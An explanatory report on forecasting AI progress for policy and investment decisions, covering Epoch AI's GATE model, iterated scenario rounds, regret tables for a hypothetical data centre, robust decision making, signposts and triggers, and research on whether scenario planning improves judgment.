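Instead of estimating each link by judgment, economists can calculate AI and the economy together. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of this kind, with three connected modules:

1. Investment buys chips, factories and data centres and pays for research into better hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the supply of computing after allowing for better algorithms.
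2. Effective compute determines what share of work AI can automate and how many "digital workers" are available to do it.
3. The automated work, human workers and capital produce the economy's output. Part of that output becomes new investment in AI, and the cycle continues.

Suppose a recession cuts AI investment by $100 billion, and for each dollar of lost investment, weaker AI leads investors to cut another 40 cents the following year. The losses are $100 billion, then $40 billion, then $16 billion, eventually totaling about $167 billion. A planner who adjusts the map only for the first cut misses two-fifths of the loss. If each extra dollar of investment instead led to more than one extra dollar the following year, growth would accelerate until something limited it. *GATE* includes several such limits, among them energy, the cost of expanding production quickly, and work that AI cannot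 yet do.

Users can change the assumptions in an interactive version. For example, they can assume that workers displaced by automation move smoothly to the remaining jobs, or that they leave the labour force permanently. These are deliberate extremes, and a labour ministry could run both to see how much its conclusions depend on what displaced workers do.

To make the calculation possible, *GATE* leaves out the availability and quality of training data, productivity growth unrelated to AI, and the new kinds of work that may appear during automation. Its basic version also assumes that a single benevolent planner with perfect foresight chooses investment to maximize people's total consumption over time, whereas real investors may panic and sell. Users can add uncertainty about how much computing automation requires, or make the planner undervalue research, but neither option models a financial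 crash.

A user who wants to study a war or an election in *GATE* has to translate it into economic terms, such as higher costs for building data centres, and someone still has to judge how likely the event is and how large its effects would be. *GATE* also doesn't represent separate technologies as a map does. The port's managers in the earlier example need to know when AI can run cranes in fog, and they can't learn that from the share of all work that AI can automate. The model is better than a fixed map for testing whether an investment boom could pay for itself, but worse for deciding when to replace a particular group of workers.

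### Going back and forth between map and scenarios

A simpler way to include feedback is to hold the map fixed during each round and revise it between rounds. In Gruetzemacher's framework, lessons from one map already inform the next, perhaps once a year. Planners could also do this within a single exercise by asking AI experts how the events would change the map, then asking the event forecasters to review the revised map.

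Suppose AI experts give a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if no country bans chip exports, and 20% if one does. Political analysts think governments will respond to forecasts. They put the chance of a ban at 10%, plus 4 percentage points for every 10 points of the milestone's forecast chance. The first round assumes no ban when forecasting the milestone:

| Round | Chance of the milestone | Chance of a ban |
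|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 34% |
| 2 | 46% | 29% |
| 3 | 49% | 29% |
| 4 | 48% | 29% |

The original map overstated the chance of reaching the milestone by about 12 points. The second round removed most of that error, and the third and fourth made almost no difference. Two rounds would be enough for many decisions.

This approach keeps the named technologies and dates that a large economic model loses, and it can include politics that nobody knows how to put into equations. The main drawback is how much of the experts' time it takes. Each round may take weeks, and AI could change in the meantime. The two groups may also start to agree because they have read each other's work, which removes much of the value of asking them separately. The planners need to keep the first-round answers to check whether later changes came from new reasons or from deference.

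The rounds do not always settle on one forecast. If governments always imposed a ban when the published forecast exceeded 50%, and never otherwise, a forecast of 60% would cause a ban and reduce the chance to 20%. Publishing 20% would prevent the ban and return the chance to 60%. Neither forecast would be right once governments had read it. The planners would do better to publish the two conditional figures, 60% without a ban and 20% with one, which stay the same whatever governments decide.

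## How do the combined results change decisions, and is there evidence that they help?

Planners turn scenarios into a decision by estimating how well each option would do in each scenario. This often favours an option that a technology forecast alone would not, such as building in stages. Experiments suggest that working with scenarios changes what experts recommend and leads people to choose options that still work in bad conditions. There is much less evidence that the resulting decisions turn out better.

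### From scenarios to a choice

Suppose a company is considering a data centre for AI customers. It can build the whole site now, build half with an option to expand, or wait. Its planners have four scenarios, which combine fast or slow AI progress with grid power that is available or blocked. They estimate the profit from each option, in hundreds of millions of dollars:

| | Fast progress, power available | Fast progress, power blocked | Slow progress, power available | Slow progress, power blocked |
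|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fully | 10 | −4 | −3 | −6 |
| Build half, with an option to expand | 7 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building half earns less than building fully in the best scenario because the company expands later and pays more to do so.

Planners can choose without probabilities by calculating regret, which is the difference between what an option earns in a scenario and what the best option for that scenario would have earned. For example, if AI progress is fast and power is available, a company that waited earns nothing when it could have earned 10, so its regret is 10.

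| | Fast, available | Fast, blocked | Slow, available | Slow, blocked | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fully | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Build half | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A company that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should build half. But this rule's answer can depend on options that nobody would choose. If the company also considered a reckless plan for a site twice as large, which would earn 20 in the best scenario and lose between 12 and 20 in the others, the largest regret would rise to 13 for building half but only to 10 for building fully. The rule would then favor building fully. It also gives a scenario with a 1% chance as much influence as one with a 60% chance.

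Planners who are willing to use probabilities can compare average profits instead. Suppose they are certain that AI progress will be fast, and let p be the chance that power is blocked. The average profits are

Build fully: 10 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 10 − 14p

Build half: 7 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 7 − 7p

The two are equal when p, the chance of blocked power, is 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, the company should build half, even though it has no doubts about the technology. It should switch at a lower probability if a loss of $400 million would bankrupt it.

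Most companies are unsure about both factors. Suppose fast progress has a 60% chance, and the chance of blocked power is 30% with fast progress and 20% with slow progress. Building half then earns the most on average. The planners can also work out how much better the company would do if it learned the truth about either factor before choosing:

| What the company knows | Best plan | Average profit |
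|---|---|---|
| Only the probabilities | Build half | $278 million |
| Whether AI progress will be fast | Build fully if it is fast, otherwise wait | $348 million |
| Whether power will be available | Build fully if it is available, otherwise wait | $324 million |
| Both | Build fully if progress is fast and power is available, otherwise wait | $420 million |

Perfect knowledge of AI progress would be worth $70 million to the company, and perfect knowledge of the power supply would be worth $46 million. Knowing both would be worth $142 million, more than the sum of the two, because building fully is profitable only when both conditions hold. Real forecasts are far from perfect, so these figures are upper limits on what the company should pay for a forecast.

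The choice also depends on how much people think they could gain. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that, in RAND exercises on an AGI crisis, participants who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the American government's usual procedures. If a first-mover advantage doubled the company's best-case profit from building fully, the company should keep that plan until the chance of blocked power reached 76%, compared with 43% without the advantage. Two boards that agree on every probability could therefore still make different choices if they expect different gains.

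### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND for problems with far more than four scenarios. A robust plan does well compared with its alternatives across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Analysts start by running each proposed plan through a computer model of many possible futures and looking for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and run it again.

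fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a think tank's review of more than 100 books and articles, describes an early use of the method. The researchers wanted to cut greenhouse gas emissions while supporting economic growth. They could tax carbon, subsidise low-carbon technology, or do both. They found 30 uncertain inputs, such as the cost of solar power, and combined them into 1,611 plausible futures. Having a carbon tax was always better than not having one. A subsidy was also worthwhile except where climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. The researchers therefore had to put probabilities on only two of the 30 inputs, and they concluded that a tax and a subsidy together were more likely to meet the goals.

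Software can help find the conditions in which a plan fails, a step called scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines a scenario as a set of futures in which a policy misses its goals. Unlike in intuitive logics, the plan's failures determine which scenarios are worth discussing.

For the data centre, six uncertain factors with four possible values each would give 4,096 futures. The software might find that building half the centre loses money mainly when power arrives more than three years late and the price of computing also falls by more than half. The company could then negotiate a lease with a clause that lets it cancel after two years without power. It would need to estimate the chance of the delay and the price fall happening together only if the clause were expensive.

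Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, worries, as Pierre Wack did about forecasts, that computer models fail when officials have many options and disagree about what the data mean. Modellers may respond by adding detail. A forecast of Ukrainian harvests that separates wheat, rye and buckwheat looks more accurate, but fewer people can understand the model well enough to challenge it.

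Robust decision making also relies on a model, so an error in the model can affect every future it produces. If nobody thinks to include a ban on new data centres, none of the 4,096 futures will contain one. The number of futures in which a plan fails depends on which values the analyst chooses to test, so it is not a probability. An analyst who tests more long power delays will produce more futures in which building half loses money, although the real risk has not changed.

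Some recent AI policy proposals take a similar approach without the computer model. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can. It does not propose a way to win the race or slow it down. At a January 2026 meeting with members of Congress, experts discussed "no-regrets" actions to prepare for misuse and loss of control of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

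Few actions have zero regret in every scenario. Even building half, the most robust of the company's options, has a regret of 3 in one scenario and 2 in another. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination, because these would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They also point out that money spent on precautions is no longer available for present problems, and that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups. Nobody can count the inventions that such rules prevent, so planners easily underestimate the loss.

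### Signposts and triggers

An option to expand is valuable only if the company knows when to use it. Planners therefore choose signposts, which are events or measurements that would show which scenario is coming true. They can also agree on a trigger, the signpost reading at which they will act or review the plan.

Suppose the company is certain of fast progress and gives blocked power a 30% chance, so it intends to build fully. Before it signs the main contract, the grid operator is due to approve the site's substation by June. The planners think the operator has a 70% chance of missing that deadline if power is going to be blocked and a 20% chance if it is not. If the deadline passes without approval, the chance of blocked power becomes

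(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 60%

That is above 43%, so the company should build half the site. If approval comes on time, the chance falls to 14% and the company should build the full site.

A petition by local residents would be a weaker signpost. If it has a 40% chance of appearing when power is going to be blocked and a 30% chance otherwise, seeing one raises the probability of a block only to 36%. The company would still build fully, so the petition is hardly worth tracking by itself. Two independent signs of that strength, however, would raise the probability to just past 43%. Planners can test a proposed signpost by asking whether any reading of it would change what they do.

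A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a labour ministry needs two years to set up income support and wants it ready before AI can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 170 working hours. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the ministry has to start when AI can do 16-hour tasks, but if it doubles every four months, the ministry has to start when AI can do tasks of less than three hours. Measured job losses may be the right signal for activating labour policies, but Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years to find the money and build retraining capacity. The ministry therefore needs an early trigger for setting up the system and a later one for starting payments.

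Sarma and colleagues propose indicators in five areas: AI's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, measurable economic value, spending on computing power, and abilities that affect national security.

Sarma and colleagues give two triggers for rethinking the assumption of slow progress: AI completing multi-week software projects, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both are difficult to measure. A two-week project is about 80 hours of work, but METR considers its own estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The share of AI research that is automated depends on what counts as automation. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In August, however, the company said that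 Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). From these self-reported figures, a government might conclude either that AI had passed the 50% mark or that it was only about halfway there.

Indicators also become outdated. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which AI remained well below expert level. By September, Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

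For reasons like these, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and reached mass use without any single milestone causing a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI crosses it. But if a trigger commits nobody to anything, officials can explain away each new result. A planner could instead commit to a review within 30 days, or withhold funding for the second half of a project until the board votes to continue. The board would then have to consider the evidence, though it could still decide what the evidence meant.

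### How good are the forecasts behind these decisions?

There is good evidence that people can learn to forecast political events better. In a study that fp21 cites, untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, compared with 41% for those who had an hour of training. That is a worthwhile gain for so little training, but trained forecasters still make many mistakes.

Forecasting models can also become outdated. A task force set up by the CIA used data from 1955 to 1994 to build a model that predicted which countries would suffer civil wars, coups or genocide. It correctly identified 86% of cases of instability over the next ten years. When researchers applied it to 2005–2014, it identified only 35%, because the causes of instability had changed. A planner who updates the technology map but reuses old political forecasts could make the same kind of error.

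Technology forecasts have been wrong too, even over short periods. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and generalists with excellent forecasting records both underestimated progress. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the generalists' forecasts were still too low. This supports the fixed-map procedure's division of work, although one experiment on test scores can't show who would be better at forecasting AI ten years ahead.

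### Do scenarios improve judgment?

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three one-day workshops at American transport agencies that had to choose which roads, railways and port facilities to build over the next 30 years. Participants, including company owners, logistics executives and government planners, judged each proposed investment before seeing any scenario, again after a morning spent on one scenario, and again after hearing how other groups had judged the same investments in different scenarios.

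Phadnis and colleagues compared the experts' judgments before the workshop with those at the end of it in two of the three studies:

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of judgments compared | 343 | 285 |
| Judgments that changed | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Overall confidence | No significant change | 81.1% before, 81.4% after |

The experts favoured an investment more after studying a scenario in which it proved useful, and less if it did not. The effect depended on how confident they had been beforehand. They also came to prefer more flexible ways of making specific investments, as the data-centre company would if it switched from building fully to building half.

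The workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. Some of the changes may therefore have come from a day of discussion with colleagues, or from people giving slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Random changes of mind would not explain why judgments moved in the direction of the scenario, though. That result also shows how much the choice of scenarios influences experts' judgments. If a planner leaves out the blocked power scenario, experts may favor building fully more than they should.

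Scenario planning is supposed to reduce overconfidence, but experiments on this have had mixed results. Phadnis and colleagues report that MBA students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology students became more confident in theirs. Transport experts' average confidence hardly changed.

Phadnis and colleagues found only one experiment on the quality of decisions, by Meissner and Wulf (2013). In it, scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. Participants also rated their own decisions more highly. But they were students, and their ratings may not reflect how good the decisions were.

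Scenarios can also distort probabilities. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported that experts who worked through detailed scenarios could raise the probability of each outcome until the total exceeded 100%. Suppose the company's planners start with a 35% chance of blocked power and a 65% chance of available power. After a day of working through vivid scenarios for both, they say 50% and 80%. If the board looks only at the 50%, it will build half. Dividing both figures by their total of 130% gives a 38% chance of blocked power, and the company should still build fully. This assumes that the scenarios inflated both figures by the same proportion, so it is better to ask the planners to revise their estimates until they add up to 100%.

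### Scenarios against forecasts

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts directly. The researchers asked participants to recommend a way of managing a fishery that would meet several goals despite great uncertainty. All participants explored a large set of options with a computer tool. According to Columbia University's project description of the same name, the tool gave one group best-estimate probabilities and the other group alternative scenarios.

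The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Unlike the transport workshops, this experiment had a comparison group, so it gives stronger evidence that the way planners present uncertainty can change decisions.

A robust strategy can be a poor choice. If the data-centre company is certain of fast progress and the chance of blocked power is only 10%, building fully earns $860 million on average and building half earns $630 million. A board that concentrated on the worst case would build half and give up $230 million on average. That might be right if a loss would ruin the company, but a large company with many sites would usually do better to build fully. To tell whether scenarios improved a decision, a researcher has to know the odds and how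 much loss the decision-maker can bear.

### What happens in real organisations

Studies of real organisations rarely settle whether scenarios help, because successful organisations may simply have more time and money to spend on them. fp21 describes a study that compared 70 firms' foresight work in 2008 with their profitability in 2015. Firms that did about as much foresight work as their circumstances called for had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 10% for those that did somewhat less or somewhat more. The seven-year gap makes it less likely that the profits caused the foresight, but well-run firms may be good at both judging how much planning they need and making money. fp21 also warns that some researchers in the field work as foresight consultants, which gives them a reason to find that it works.

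Participants often like the exercises more than the results seem to justify. A year after a workshop in Mali on the future of local farming, 92% of participants said it had helped them build relationships and 62% said it had led to new behaviour, but the researchers found no obvious changes in policy. Twenty years after New Zealand's 1997 health scenarios, participants told researchers that colleagues had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them.

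Other scenarios may have had an effect after their intended audience rejected them. Chermack and colleagues describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team was asked in 2005 to help plan for the next twenty years. It wrote three scenarios, including one in which NASA would connect commercial and foreign space programmes. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders dismissed commercial human spaceflight as unrealistic and wrote their own scenarios. Yet the centre later formed partnerships with industry, appointed a chief technologist and adopted some of the team's language. The account is detailed because it comes from someone who led the study and had worked at NASA for more than three decades, but it can't show how much of the change came from the scenarios and how much from the success of commercial rockets.

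Legal requirements do not guarantee that anyone will use scenarios seriously. Chermack and colleagues summarise an analysis of 24 large Australian companies' reports on climate risk. Most companies gave little detail about how they built their scenarios or how these affected strategy, and only some could point to a change in investment or risk management. A government that required AI companies to publish scenarios might get similar documents.

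### Why policymakers ignore forecasts

Even accurate forecasts may not reach decision-makers. After the forecasting tournament in which Tetlock's volunteers did so well, researchers found virtually no evidence that even the most accurate forecasts had appeared in intelligence reports, let alone influenced policymakers, according to fp21.

Spokojny (2022) argues in *Forecasting in Policymaking* that advocates relied too much on publishing accurate forecasts, assuming officials would read them and change their minds. Officials who take no part in forecasting may instead quote only the forecasts they agree with. They may also see forecasters as a threat to their authority. Expertise does not solve this problem. In an experiment that fp21 cites, people with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore an algorithm's advice, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

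Information about uncertainty also gets lost on the way up an organisation. Popper describes what the economist Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption. Junior staff know which sources are weak, but they leave these doubts out of the summaries they send their superiors. An analyst might write that power will probably be available, with a chance of delay between 20% and 50%. If the board reads only that "power is likely to be available", its members can't see that the range includes 43%, the chance of delay at which the company should change its plan.

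Scenarios can lose their value once everyone has agreed on them. According to Popper, the American armed services negotiated a costly set of approved scenarios for defence planning, and then nobody wanted to change them because a new scenario might have made one service's favourite programme look unnecessary. The scenarios were meant to make planners consider uncertainty, but once they were approved, planning ignored any uncertainty they left out. Foresight offices often disappear in reorganisations, and Popper says those that survive have made other departments want their work.

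The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* gives similar reasons why well-made scenarios fail to affect policy. The scenarios may contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people who matter, or have no proper place in the organisation. These explanations are plausible, but the agency notes that there is little research on the subject.

A practical response is to agree on the decision rule before asking for the forecast. The data-centre company's planners could ask the board how likely blocked power would have to be before it built only half. If the board says 43%, the analysts know to report whether the chance is above or below that figure, and how sure they are. If the board would build fully whatever the probability, it should not pay for the forecast. Spokojny suggests a similar approach, in which forecasters estimate how likely each proposed policy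 is to succeed and compare it with doing nothing. Officials would then have to state what success meant. This approach would also take more time and money and draw forecasters into political disputes. He adds that nobody has rigorously studied how well such conditional forecasting works. The fixed-map procedure also depends on conditional forecasting.

### The missing test

None of these studies tests the combined method against a technology forecast alone. The transport workshops compared the same experts before and after they used scenarios. Gong and colleagues compared scenarios with forecasts in a study about fish, but did not give anyone both. Some studies in fp21's review found that averaging a statistical forecast with an expert's adjusted version is more accurate than using either one. But both forecasts estimate the same quantity, so the finding does not show that adding political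 scenarios to a technology map leads to better choices. The British health department's work with the government's AI scenarios shows that officials can use them, but researchers would need to know what the department would have decided without them to judge their effect.

Researchers could test directly whether the combined results improve decisions by randomly dividing planners into three groups. The first would receive a technology map, and the second would receive the same map with scenarios and conditional forecasts for power, trade and politics. The third would receive the map and discuss technology for as long as the second group spent on the added material, to check whether any improvement came simply from more thought. All three groups would choose among the same investments, and the researchers would run each choice through thousands of simulated futures. Scoring choices by their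 average result would avoid rewarding a bad decision that happened to turn out well.

Suppose half the people with only the map would make the best choice, and the combined method would raise that to 65%. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The transport workshops used three or four scenarios with 10 to 15 experts for each, or at most about 60 people, so even a comparison of two groups would need several times as many.

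The designers could easily decide the result by accident through how often they made blocked power occur in the simulation. People who had read about power would do better if it was common, but the extra material would distract them if it was rare. To reduce this risk, independent experts could set the probabilities before anyone wrote the scenarios, and the researchers could repeat the test in several simulated worlds, including some where only technology matters.

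Organisations could collect weaker evidence more easily. Before reading the scenarios, a department's officials could write down what they would choose based on the technology forecast alone. They could then record their final choice, the probability that would have changed it, and their reasons. These records would show how often the extra work changed a decision, though not whether it improved the decision. They would also help the department decide whether the work was worth the delay. Canada's government foresight centre says a study of a complex issue takes between two and twelve months, according to fp21. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it could grow eightfold during the longest of those studies, so a planner might do better with a rough version in two months and a revision later.
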